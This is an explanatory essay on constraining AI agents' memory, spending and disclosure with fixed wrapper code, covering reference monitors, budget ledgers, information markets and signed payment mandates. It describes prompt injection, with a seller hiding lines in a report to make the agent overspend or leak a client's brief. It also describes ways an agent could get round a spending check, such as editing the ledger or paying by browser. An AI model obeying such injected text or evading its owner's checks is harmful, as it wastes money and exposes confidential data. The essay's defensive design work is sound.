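# Enforcing what an AI agent may remember, spend and disclose with fixed code around the model

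## How an agent remembers, pays and sends

An AI agent consists of a language model and ordinary software, called the wrapper, that runs the model in a loop so that it can use tools and keep notes. Companies sell agents that write and test code, search the web, answer email and place orders. The model only turns one piece of text into another, while the wrapper builds the model's input and carries out or refuses its requests.

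An agent stores information, some of which it may have no right to keep. It also spends its owner's money and sends messages and search queries that can leak secrets. The owner can try to limit these actions through the model's instructions, the wrapper's code, or a reviewer who checks what the agent does.

Suppose a consultancy gives a research agent 100 credits to spend and a confidential brief from a client. An online seller offers three relevant reports at 35, 40 and 50 credits, and lets the agent read all of them before paying, on condition that it keeps only what it buys. This condition addresses the inspection paradox, in which buyers cannot judge information without reading it but have little reason to pay once they have read it. The budget covers any two reports but not all three, which together cost 125 credits. So the agent has to stay within 100 credits, forget any report it does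 not buy, and keep the client's brief from the seller.

### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a single turn of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The wrapper first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one call. It consists of general instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, and a running list of messages. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of the sandbox (the restrictions on which files and network addresses a command may access), any standing instructions from the user's settings, and the agent's working folder. Each message has a role, such as "developer" or "user", which marks how much weight the model should give it.

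The model then returns text. If the text contains a tool call, which is a structured request for some action, the wrapper parses the request and carries it out. In Bolin's example, the request is to run a shell command that prints the file README.md. The wrapper adds both the request and the command's output to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer without a tool call, which ends the turn. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

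In one pass, the research agent's model might return a request to inspect the 40-credit report. The wrapper fetches the text and adds it to the messages, so the model has the report in its context on the next call. If the model then returns a request to buy the report, the wrapper either moves 40 credits to the seller or declines.

The wrapper can decline an action because the model has no other way to act. Anthropic tells developers in *How tool use works* that "the model never runs anything on its own," and in most cases the developer's own code performs the action. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer's program usually learns of a search only after it has happened. If the research agent's query names the client, the name has already been sent by the time the consultancy's code sees the query. To keep control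 of what is sent, the consultancy can switch that tool off or supply its own search tool that runs through the wrapper.

### Memory as something the wrapper does

A model's weights, the numbers that its training produced, stay fixed while it is in use. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", so Codex sends the entire conversation again with every request. An agent appears to remember its last step because the wrapper supplies a record of that step.

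The developer can edit this record. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, earlier messages in the model's name "don't have to come from Claude", Anthropic's model; the developer can write them. The developer can also shorten or drop them. If the consultancy's wrapper removes the text of an unbought report from the message list, the next call gives the model none of that report, unless a copy or paraphrase remains elsewhere in the context.

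Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that proviso, because copies accumulate in several places, and the provider may hold one. OpenAI offers to store conversations so that developers don't have to resend them. By default it saves each response for 30 days, but items attached to its conversation objects have no 30-day limit. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, with threads that expire five minutes after the last request and disappear within an hour of their last use. The model still has no memory of its own with either feature, because the stored text goes back into the context on each call, and OpenAI bills for it as input again. Anyone who uses these features and wants an agent to lose a report also has to deal with the provider's copy.

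The wrapper also cannot read some of the record. Codex receives parts of the model's reasoning encrypted and passes them back on the next call, but only OpenAI's servers can decrypt them. If the model has reasoned about a report it did not buy, the wrapper can discard all of that reasoning but cannot check it for passages from the report.

Developers let an agent keep information between conversations by adding a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the model. The wrapper copies text from the store into later contexts. In Anthropic's memory tool, the store is a folder of files. The model asks the wrapper to create, read or change a file, and the developer's application executes the request and decides where the data is kept, according to Anthropic. In Anthropic's consumer products, users can also view the store by topic and edit or delete entries, according to Anthropic's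 *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. An agent's memory is therefore mostly text that ordinary software can log, filter and erase. The exception is what the model absorbed in training, which is stored in the weights, where the wrapper can't access it.

### What happens when the context fills up

Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text per call, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn’t Know Itself*, puts the usual window at about 200,000 tokens and an academic paper at roughly 10,000, so in a review of thirty papers, the papers alone exceed the window. Wrappers handle this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with something shorter.

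The replacement can work in different ways. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule under which software deletes old tool results once the conversation passes a set length. The outcome is predictable because the rule does not depend on what the results contained. More often, a model writes a summary, as in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* and early versions of Codex. Codex now calls a special OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of messages. The list includes an encrypted item that Bolin says preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

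Summarizing an agent's context makes it harder to enforce a limit on what the agent keeps. Suppose the research agent reads all three reports, its context fills up, and a model condenses everything so far into a page. That page may well include the main finding of a report the agent didn't buy, and a wrapper that later deletes the original report would miss it. The summary can also lose what the agent ought to keep. In Waites's example, someone mentions a gambling problem to a chatbot and then talks about sports for four hours. After a few rounds of compaction, the summary may cover only sports, and the chatbot may then give betting tips. His remedy is pinning, where the wrapper copies chosen passages unchanged into each new context.

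The agent's own account of its memory does not help much here. Waites built a compaction routine in which separate software pauses the agent, has another model summarise its context, replaces the context with the summary and resumes the agent. He set it to trigger after a single message, then asked the agent whether it had undergone compaction. The agent answered that it had not. It correctly described the summary in its context but attributed it to a briefing that the system provides at the start of a session. When Waites had the wrapper add a line giving the number of compactions so far, the same model answered correctly. This is one informal test, but the explanation is fairly general. The model can report only on what is in its context, and compaction removes the evidence that anything else was there.

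### A spending rule in the prompt and in the payment function

The consultancy could write "do not spend more than 100 credits" in the agent's instructions. The sentence then becomes part of the context, next to the client's brief, the seller's catalogue and the text of the reports, and it works only to the extent that the model adds up its purchases correctly and stops in time. Or the consultancy could put the rule in the function that makes payments:

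```
buy(report):
    price = price in the seller's signed catalogue
    if spent + price > 100: refuse
    spent = spent + price
    pay the seller and return the report
```

Suppose the agent has bought two reports, at 50 and 40 credits, so `spent` is 90. The model then requests the third report, at 35. The function computes a total of 125 and rejects the purchase. Even an excellent argument that the third report is essential can't change the result, because the function doesn't take the model's reasons as input.

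Codex describes its sandbox to the model in a context message, so that the model doesn't attempt things that will fail. Separate software enforces the sandbox on shell commands. Anthropic similarly advises that developers should check even the format of an answer in code, because an instruction in the prompt does not guarantee it.

A model may break a rule by forgetting it or miscounting. It may also break one because of prompt injection, in which someone else's text, contained in data the agent reads, acts on the model as an instruction. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one long text. The seller could hide a line in a sample report telling the agent to buy all three titles at once, or to quote the client's brief in the next inquiry "for licensing purposes". Roles are meant to make the model give such text less weight, but the text stays in the context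 and the model may still follow it.

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared rules written in the prompt with rules enforced by code under such attacks. They gave two small open models tasks in which a tool returned data containing an attacker's instruction, and ran 156 attack episodes for each model and defence. The forbidden actions included unauthorised emails and configuration changes; the tests did not involve budgets. A warning in the prompt reduced how often the smaller model followed the attacker from 67% to 65% of episodes, and the larger model from 86% to 55%. In another condition, code checked each tool call against what the user's task required. The models still proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the code let only 1.3% and 7.7% through.

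That is a large gap, but the experiment does not show that code always works better. A different defence, which labelled untrusted text and had a second model look for injections, cut the rates to 12% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger, beating the code on the larger model. The attackers in these runs used fixed texts that did not adapt to the defence. The code did far better in simulations with adaptive attackers, but those simulations assume that model-based defences weaken as attacks grow stronger, which the larger model's results contradicted. Both models are also much weaker than the ones in commercial agents, so the exact percentages probably do not carry over.

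### The reference monitor and the trusted base

The payment function can fail too. If it accepted the price from the model's request, the model could offer 5 credits for a 50-credit report. If it kept `spent` in a file that the agent's other tools could edit, the agent could reset the total to zero. And if the agent had the consultancy's card number and a web browser, it could pay without calling the function.

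Computer security has had a standard for this sort of check since long before language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs of his own. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The written rules that such a monitor applies are its policy. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism:

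- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- Every access must go through it. If the designers exempt some program from checking, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards itself.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

The panel used these requirements to explain why the systems of the time fell short. One Honeywell operating system, GCOS III, confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

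The agent with a card number and a browser fails the second requirement, and real agents have similar gaps. Codex applies its sandbox only to its own shell tool. External tools that users connect must enforce their own restrictions, so a claim that Codex cannot touch a certain folder is true only if each of those tools also blocks access to it. These tools are part of what security engineers call the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

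Researchers who build monitors for agents try to keep the language model out of the trusted base. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker may control every command the agent issues. Its trusted base still includes the operating system's kernel, the software that traces each command, the temporary file system in which commands run before approval, the network proxy, the code that works out what a command did, and the tools that verify and execute the policy. For their trusted base, Aljumaily and colleagues list the monitor, the policy, the tools, the software that tracks untrusted data, and the channel through which a person approves actions. A bug in any of these components can break the guarantee, but a confused or hijacked model should not be able to.

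This kind of monitor enforces only the rules it has. The payment function will stop a purchase that brings the total to 101 credits, but it will approve a worthless report for 35. It is harder to use a comparison of two numbers to check whether a sentence in an email gives away the client's plans, or whether a note in the memory store restates a report the agent didn't buy.

People who work on these limits disagree about where to put them. Some would put them in fixed code around the model, where nothing the model reads or writes can change them. Others say the most important limits depend on meaning and purpose, so another model or a person must judge how to apply them. A third group argues that an outsider, such as the seller of the reports, cannot see which code the consultancy runs, so the consultancy must also prove it with secure hardware such as enclaves. Enclaves are sealed areas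 of a computer that even its owner is not meant to be able to read.

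## A market where agents forget what they do not buy

The seller in the research agent's case lets a buyer read three reports before paying for any of them. Few sellers would offer this to a human analyst, who would remember the main findings even if she bought nothing. Arrow (1962) described this inspection paradox in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, while explaining why competitive markets invest too little in research. He wrote that a buyer who has seen enough to value the information "has in effect acquired it without cost."

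Arrow noted that the problem would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in how the information is used, but he doubted that the law could fully protect such rights. Using information productively reveals some of it, employees take it to their next firm, and it is hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. A buyer who cannot inspect the information therefore relies on a cruder guide, such as the average value of that kind of information in the past.

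Suppose three in ten reports of this kind are worth 100 credits to the consultancy and the rest are worth nothing. The average is 30 credits, so the consultancy won't pay 40 for any of them, and even the good reports go unsold. If it could read the reports first and keep only those it paid for, it would buy the good ones and gain 60 credits on each, and the seller would receive 40 credits on each. Both gains depend on the consultancy's agent actually forgetting the reports it doesn't buy.

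### The Information Bazaar

In *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built a simulated market on this idea, called the Information Bazaar. They published a version of the paper at the Conference on Language Modeling as *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models* (Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues, 2024). The central claim of both versions is that vendors can safely give agents temporary access to text they would otherwise have to hide, because the agents can forget it.

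Each buyer agent in the Bazaar works for someone who has a question and a budget. Each vendor agent sells passages from documents that its owner has the rights to. A round of trading goes as follows:

1. The buyer agent posts a tender on a bulletin board, giving its query and the most it may spend.
2. Vendor agents search their documents for matching passages and reply with a limited number of quotes. A quote contains the full text of the passage, its price and a score for how well it matches the query.
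3. Software on the buyer's side removes duplicates, keeps the 50 best-scoring quotes and uses a small ranking model to cut these to three.
4. A language model reads the three passages with their prices and marks each one "Buy" or "Pass".
5. The marketplace pays the vendors of the accepted passages and erases the rejected ones from the agent's memory.
6. The model drafts an answer from what it has bought. It may also write follow-up questions, and each of these starts a new tender.

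Trading stops when the model generates no more questions, the budget runs out, or the tree of questions reaches a set depth. The agent then works back up the tree, using the answers to follow-up questions to improve the answers above them, and gives its owner the result.

### What the code does and what the model decides

The code makes the agent forget a passage by leaving it out of the next prompt, so the model has almost no part in the forgetting. Rahaman and colleagues' published prompt for choosing quotes has slots for the question, the passages, their prices and the remaining balance. Their prompt for drafting an answer takes only the accepted passages, and their prompt for follow-up questions takes only the question and the current answer.

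This also keeps paraphrases of unbought passages out of later steps. Rahaman and colleagues found that the model often chose better if it wrote out a debate between two characters, one who wants the best information and one who guards the money. In their sample debate, the characters restate some of the content of the options, including those they go on to reject, so a wrapper that kept the debate in the context would keep the gist of unbought passages. The published prompts for the later steps have no slot for the debate, so only its verdicts carry over.

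The spending limit looks weaker. The prompt states the budget in a sentence that either orders the model not to exceed the balance or asks the two characters to choose within it. Some code must track the balance, because the rounds end when the money is gone, but Rahaman and colleagues describe no check that refuses a purchase the balance can't cover. A payment function like the consultancy's would add that check in a few lines of code.

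The code cannot stop the model from drawing on what it learned in training, though the prompt for refining an answer tells it to use the information supplied and not its "world knowledge". The model also decides which passages are worth their price and what to ask next, so the market's usefulness depends on the model's judgement.

### What the experiments found

Rahaman and colleagues stocked the market with passages from 725 research papers on language models, most of them from 2023. They had a model write questions that particular passages would answer, and kept 110 after filtering. The passage each question was written from counted as its "gold" passage, the best one to buy. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (70B) as buyers. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

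One experiment offered each model a gold passage and two alternatives. The alternatives cost 10 credits each, and the price of the gold passage varied from 0 to 80 credits. The model either read the passages before choosing or saw only the titles of the papers and sections. The table shows, in per cent, how reading the passages changed what each model bought.

| What the model bought | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) |
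|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gold passage | +17.24 | +4.79 | +18.34 |
| Gold and others | +1.38 | +3.83 | −13.06 |
| Only alternatives | −14.75 | −3.45 | −6.65 |
| Nothing | −6.90 | −6.71 | +3.63 |

All three models bought the gold passage alone more often when they could read it, though the change was small for GPT-3.5. Part of Llama 2's gain seems to come from less often buying other passages alongside the gold one. The size of the effects is harder to interpret. The four outcomes cover every case, so changes in percentage points should add up to zero for each model, but they don't. The figures may be relative changes, or there may be an error.

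When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-4 and Llama 2 consistently avoided buying both, while GPT-3.5 did so only with the debate prompt. When one rewording cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes. Llama 2 was also biased against cheap passages, perhaps because it took a low price as a sign of low quality.

The order of the passages also affected which one the models chose. For ten questions, Rahaman and colleagues showed each model three passages in all six possible orders. Llama 2 chose the last passage more often at the expense of the middle one, GPT-3.5 tended not to choose the first, and GPT-4 had a slight bias against the last.

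To test the quality of the final answers, the researchers gave a Llama 2 agent budgets from 10 to 200 credits in a market where the average passage cost about 10. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and the ratings rose with the budget. For the same amount spent, answers tended to be better when the agent could read passages before buying them. Without inspection, answers stopped improving at about 50 credits. Using a model to judge answers is debatable, but two people who marked 50 of the same comparisons agreed with GPT-4 about as often as with each other.

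These experiments give some reason to think that inspection helps buyers. They don't test the forgetting, since no experiment tried to get a rejected passage into a later answer or had a vendor plant instructions in a passage. A theorem in the paper's appendix, that inspection cannot lower a buyer's expected utility, adds little because it rests on the assumption that reading a passage never makes it less desirable. That assumption fails in the consultancy's case, where reading shows that seven reports in ten are worthless and much of the benefit comes from finding that out. A simpler and better argument is that a buyer that can read first and then decline without paying should do at least as well as one that has to guess, provided it judges competently what it reads.

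Newer models are not obviously competent in that sense either. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which assistant agents buy from agents that represent businesses. Frontier models came close to the best possible outcome only under ideal search conditions, and their results got much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. The Bazaar's code removes the reward for speed by collecting the quotes and showing the last three together, but one of them still has to come first in the prompt.

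Sellers may also cheat in ways that Rahaman and colleagues did not simulate. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, 2026), a separate project, includes a market in which one deceptive agent uses several seller identities to post a flood of fraudulent listings. The Information Bazaar limits how many quotes each vendor may submit, but that limit would do little against someone who could register as twenty vendors.

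### Everyone trusts the operator

Rahaman and colleagues describe the marketplace as a "market regulator" that controls the buyer agents to prevent them from taking information without paying. Vendors have to trust that the marketplace's operator runs the code that does this. They hand over the full text with every quote, and the paper describes no log or audit that would let them confirm that text the buyer did not purchase was erased. If the operator uses a model on another company's servers, that company receives the passages too. These problems don't matter in a simulation, where one program runs all the participants.

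If the consultancy ran the buyer agent on its own computers, it could copy each quote as it arrived, and the seller would face Arrow's problem again. A real seller would probably want a contract, a marketplace operator with a reputation to lose, or evidence from secure hardware that the erasing code is running.

The buyer also takes risks, because the tender shows vendors its query and maximum budget. Vendors in the simulation could not change their prices in response to demand, but a real seller who knew that the consultancy had 100 credits to spend might well raise the price. A query about a client's market may also reveal something about the client's plans.

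### Using a report without buying it

An agent can benefit from a report it doesn't buy, even if the report is perfectly erased afterwards. Suppose the agent reads all three reports and learns from the 35-credit one that the 50-credit one is based on a large new survey, while the 40-credit one reuses old figures. It buys the 50-credit report and rejects the others. The wrapper then erases every word of the 35-credit report, but that text has already helped the agent make a better purchase, and its seller has earned nothing from it. The same could happen in any round of the Bazaar, since the model reads the three passages in one prompt. If the passages come from rival vendors, one vendor's unsold passage could help a competitor make the sale.

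Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, propose a protocol under which sellers can charge for some of this advice. Their starting point is a different weakness of the Bazaar, which is that reading a piece of information does not tell the buyer everything that bears on its value. They define the value of information $i$ at price $p$, once the buyer has read it, as

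$$\max_x E[U(x) \mid i] \;-\; E[U(x_0) \mid i] \;-\; p$$

Here $U$ is the buyer's utility and $x_0$ is the decision the buyer would have made without the information. The value is the improvement the buyer now expects from changing its decision, minus the price.

In their example, the buyer must state the probability of an event, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Its initial estimate is 10%. A seller knows one fact that would raise the estimate to 40% and a second that would then lower it to 20%. If both facts are free, the formula (with natural logarithms) gives 0.31 for the first fact alone and 0.04 for the two together. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use a shortcut that counts only the case where the event happens, but it also gives the first fact alone a higher value. A seller whose reward depends on this value therefore gets a higher reward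 by withholding the second fact, and the buyer can't discover the omission by inspecting the first.

Their remedy is to let others sell the correction while the agent is still deciding what to buy. The correction is also information, so the agent has to inspect it before paying and may want further advice on whether to buy it. This repeats up to a fixed depth.

Repeating the Bazaar's procedure at each level fails because the agent would forget advice as soon as it had used it to choose a purchase. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. One seller offers a warning that legumes are toxic, and another offers advice on that purchase, namely that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent buys the warning and then forgets the advice, it will choose rice, although boiled legumes are the best option. Under their recursive inspection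 protocol, the agent therefore keeps everything it buys, at every level, until the final decision.

Suppose the protocol runs with the three reports and one level of advice. Someone offers a fact-check of the 40-credit report for 5 credits, and someone else offers a review of the 50-credit report for 3.

1. The agent reads the three reports, the fact-check and the review, and decides which advice to buy. It buys the fact-check, and the code erases the review.
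2. The agent reads the three reports again, now with the fact-check. The fact-check shows that the 40-credit report is unreliable, so the agent buys the other two, and the code erases the 40-credit report.
3. The agent answers the client's question from the two reports and the fact-check, having spent 90 credits.

This follows from the rule that an agent may use information offered to help with a decision only if it has bought that information. The fact-checker therefore gets paid for influencing the choice of reports, even though the fact-check may add nothing to the final answer.

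However, the rule does not cover everything the agent reads. In step 2 the agent can see all three reports, so a remark in one can influence its choice between the other two at no charge. The review can likewise affect whether the agent buys the fact-check in step 1. To be paid for a useful remark, a seller would have to remove it from the report and offer it separately as advice.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before it knows what sellers will offer, an ideal Bayesian agent expects to do at least as well under this protocol as under any other that respects the rule. They start with any such protocol and replace its decisions, one level at a time, with the best choice given what the agent can see at that level, and they show that no replacement lowers the expected result.

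The theorem does not cover buyers who break the rule, although they have a strong incentive to do so. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that, in hindsight, the buyer would always have done best to make the same decision without paying for the information that led to it. The code therefore has to enforce the erasure after every level, which gives it more copies to find and delete than the Bazaar's single round does. The two researchers have written a working server for such a market and suggest using it for fact-checks and product inspections, but they report no trials with language models. The order biases in the two simulated markets suggest that real models do not behave like the ideal agent in the proof.

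## Rules in code: spending limits

People who want limits in fixed code argue that the limits then don't depend on predicting what the model will do. If the wrapper refuses every request that would break a rule, the rule holds whichever model sends the requests. As long as the trusted base works, the code makes violations impossible, whereas better training only makes them less likely.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) aims to block forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them". AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a payments standard that Google started, similarly treats the agent itself as a potential attacker and requires every check to run in deterministic code. Spending suits this approach especially well, because each purchase has a price and code can add prices up.

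### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a forbidden step. The monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done so far and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation shows at a definite point in a single run and can't be repaired afterward.

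"Never pay out more than 100 credits" is a safety property, because in any run that breaks it, one payment took the total past 100. "Buy at least one useful report" is not a safety property, because an agent that has bought nothing so far may still buy one. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

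Rules about secrets are harder to enforce. A message reveals a secret if the message would have been different had the secret been different, and a monitor can't check that by observing a single run. It can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages once the program has read a certain file.

The theory also explains why the guarantee still holds when the model is replaced. If every run that the wrapper permits stays within the budget, a different model can affect which of those runs occur, but it can't produce one that exceeds the limit. Monitors are also easy to combine. If one enforces the budget and another enforces a list of approved sellers, the agent has to satisfy both.

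Some safety properties still can't be enforced, because the monitor must be able to prevent the step that breaks the rule. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) added this limit to the theory by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The wrapper can prevent a payment that it makes itself, but it can only observe a merchant's charge to a stored card.

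### The ledger and its proof

The consultancy's payment function kept a single total, `spent`. A ledger that has to handle several payments at once also needs a total for payments in progress, `reserved`. With a budget of $B$, the wrapper allows a payment $p$ only if

$$\text{spent} + \text{reserved} + p \le B$$

Three operations change the totals:

```
reserve(p):    if p < 0 or spent + reserved + p > B: refuse
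               reserved = reserved + p
settle(p, a):  reserved = reserved - p     # the seller took a, at most p
               spent = spent + a
release(p):    reserved = reserved - p     # the payment definitely failed
```

The wrapper calls `reserve` before it contacts the seller and later settles or releases each reservation exactly once. The test for negative amounts prevents a "payment" of −50 from allowing another 50 credits of spending.

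A proof by induction shows that `spent + reserved` never exceeds $B$. Both totals start at zero. Suppose the sum is at most $B$ before an operation. A call to `reserve` either changes nothing or goes ahead after checking that the new sum is at most $B$. A call to `settle` replaces $p$ with an amount that is no larger, and a call to `release` lowers the sum. So the sum is still at most $B$ after the operation. Since `reserved` is never negative, `spent` can't exceed $B$ either.

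The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The model's output determines which requests arrive and in what order, and the proof covers every possible sequence of requests.

However, the proof is about two numbers in a ledger, and it applies to the consultancy's money only if the operations run one at a time, the agent can't edit the totals, sellers never take more than the wrapper reserved, and every payment goes through the ledger. Most of the practical difficulty is in meeting these conditions.

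### Two payments at once

Suppose the research agent splits its work between two sub-agents that share the 100 credits, and each asks to spend 60 at the same moment. If the wrapper uses the original function, which tracks only `spent`, this can happen:

1. For the first sub-agent, the function reads `spent` as 0, computes a total of 60 and approves the payment.
2. Before the function records that payment, it reads `spent` as 0 for the second sub-agent and approves that payment too.
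3. The wrapper pays out 120 credits.

The ledger may also be wrong afterwards. If each copy of the function writes back the 60 it computed, the ledger shows 60 credits spent, and a further request for 40 would pass.

With reservations, the first request raises `reserved` to 60. The second would bring the sum to 120, so the wrapper refuses it. This works only if the check and the update form one indivisible step, which ordinary databases can provide. Otherwise both sub-agents could pass the check before either reservation was recorded. The wrapper needs to lock the ledger only for that step, so other purchases can proceed while it waits for the seller. Agenra instead handles one call at a time, from the check until it has processed the result, which is simpler to prove correct but slower when agents work in parallel.

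The consultancy could also divide the money in advance. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) give each sub-agent its own budget, and the sub-budgets may not add up to more than the parent's. Two sub-agents with 50 credits each can't exceed the parent's budget together, but neither can make a 60-credit purchase, even if the other's money is unused. When an agent finishes, its unused money returns to a common pool. The pool is also a shared total, so it needs the same protection against simultaneous requests.

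### Payments with an unknown outcome

A payment request can also time out without showing whether the seller received the money. Suppose this happens when the agent buys the 50-credit report. If the wrapper treats the payment as failed and releases the reservation, the agent can buy the other two reports for 75 credits, which brings the total to 125 if the first payment went through. If the wrapper keeps the 50 credits reserved, it allows the 40-credit report and refuses the 35-credit one.

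Agenra is a language for writing an agent's permissions, with a monitor that counts how often the agent has used each one. Its core is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about the code, but the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core is unproved and has to be trusted. For every limited action, the monitor counts the use before the tool runs and never reverses the count, even if the tool fails or the result is unknown. In the main example of Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may send a report to Alice once. If the mail tool returns an error, the agent is not allowed to try again, because the first message may have arrived.

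The drawback is that a genuine failure uses up the only attempt. The researchers studied the message quota in Dyad, an open-source tool for building apps, which instead refunds the quota when a message fails. That seems reasonable for free chat messages, where a mistake does little harm. For money, a sensible compromise is to hold the reservation until the payment provider confirms whether the payment went through, and to give each payment a unique number so that a retry can't charge twice.

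### When a looser rule blocks more work

When permissions can run out, relaxing a rule can break work that used to succeed. In Shivakumar and colleagues' example, an agent has one permission to delete item B once and a second to delete item A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. The owner then widens the permission for B to cover either item. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A twice, which the old rules did not allow.

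A better way of choosing between permissions can't always prevent this. Suppose one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C. A request for A must use up one of them before it is clear whether the agent will ask for B or C next. The consultancy would have the same problem if it kept separate allowances for "reports or data" and "reports or software", and it could avoid the problem by keeping a single total.

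Before a new policy takes effect, Agenra can check that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed will still work. The researchers tested this on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves. The check approved all 21 that kept existing work intact and none of the 30 that broke something. Because the changes were written for the test, the result doesn't show how often real changes break existing work. The check also doesn't establish that the new policy is safe. For example, it approves a change that lets the agent send two reports instead of one, because everything that worked before still works.

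### Refunds, renewals and changing prices

If a seller refunds 40 credits, the wrapper should lower `spent` only when the payment provider confirms that the money has come back. A seller's message promising a refund could be a trick to free up budget. The owner also has to decide whether refunds restore the budget. If they do, the 100-credit limit caps the net loss and the agent may pay out more than that over time, whereas otherwise it caps total payments.

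A subscription can pass the check at sign-up and still exceed the limit months later. At 15 credits a month, the total reaches 105 in the seventh month. The merchant usually charges each renewal to a stored card, so the wrapper detects it too late to refuse. The wrapper has to act at sign-up, either by reserving the whole cost of the commitment or by paying with a card that rejects later charges.

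Prices can also change between the check and the payment. The proof assumes the seller never takes more than the reserved amount, so the wrapper should send a fixed sum rather than let the seller decide what to charge. If the price has gone up, the wrapper has to make a new reservation for the higher amount. The same rules apply to taxes, delivery fees and currency conversion.

### Payments outside the ledger

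A monitor enforces a rule only for the actions that its author listed. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that a rule against sending has to cover all of them. An agent likewise has ways to spend money other than the payment function. It may rent a server with the consultancy's cloud account, call a paid search service or accept an offer by email. Shivakumar and colleagues tested this kind of mistake by registering a tool with fewer effects than it had, and their monitor let an undeclared deletion through.

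The consultancy can reduce the risk by keeping card numbers and account passwords out of the agent's reach and paying from an account that holds only 100 credits. The bank will then reject an overspend that the ledger misses, but this doesn't help with services that bill at the end of the month.

### Tokens and computing time

Running the model costs money too. Ye and Tan describe a 2025 case in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, resulting in a $47,000 bill. Their framework sets budgets for tokens, tool calls, time and money, and stops the agent when any of them runs out.

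An agent can exceed its token budget because the wrapper gets a call's token count only after the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the wrapper stopped it.

One remedy is to reserve the most tokens a call could use, which is possible because developers can cap the length of a model's answer. If an agent has used 30,000 of its 40,000 tokens and the next input is 8,000 tokens long, the wrapper can cap the answer at 2,000. This keeps the agent within its limit but may cut the answer off. Time limits have a similar gap, because an action that passes a check just before the deadline can still run past it.

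In their largest experiment, Ye and Tan report that budgets cut token use by 90%, but the token limit probably did not cause the reduction. Pairs of agents wrote and tested code for 70 programming problems, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. Average use was 3,461 tokens in the limited runs and 34,606 in the others. The limited runs varied so little that none can have come near 50,000 tokens. The reduction must have come from the lower limit on rounds or from the prompts, which told the limited agents about their budget. The limited agents also solved fewer problems, 52.9% against 60.0%. This difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real decline.

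### Limits that the payment system checks

The consultancy's ledger works only as long as its own wrapper does. Payment companies are now building systems in which someone outside the wrapper also checks the limit. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 other companies, among them American Express and PayPal, according to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user has authorised. When the user won't be present for the purchase, version 0.2 works roughly as follows:

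1. The agent drafts the limits, for example 100 credits in total and only this seller. A trusted screen, which may not run on a language model, shows them to the user for approval. The result is a signed "open" mandate that also names the agent's cryptographic key.
2. The agent chooses a report, and the seller returns a signed statement of the item and its price.
3. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for this one purchase. It contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the seller's statement, so nobody can substitute a different price.
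4. The company that holds the user's card details compares the closed mandate with the limits in the open one, and releases a payment credential only if they match. The seller checks the order in the same way.

The budget rule in AP2's *Payment Mandate* is nearly the same as the ledger's. The requested amount plus all earlier payments under the mandate may not exceed a maximum. Other rules can restrict the size of a payment, the sellers, the dates and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. The rule on payment size requires whole cents, but its example maximum is 100.50. The units need care, because confusing dollars with cents would change the limit by a factor of 100.

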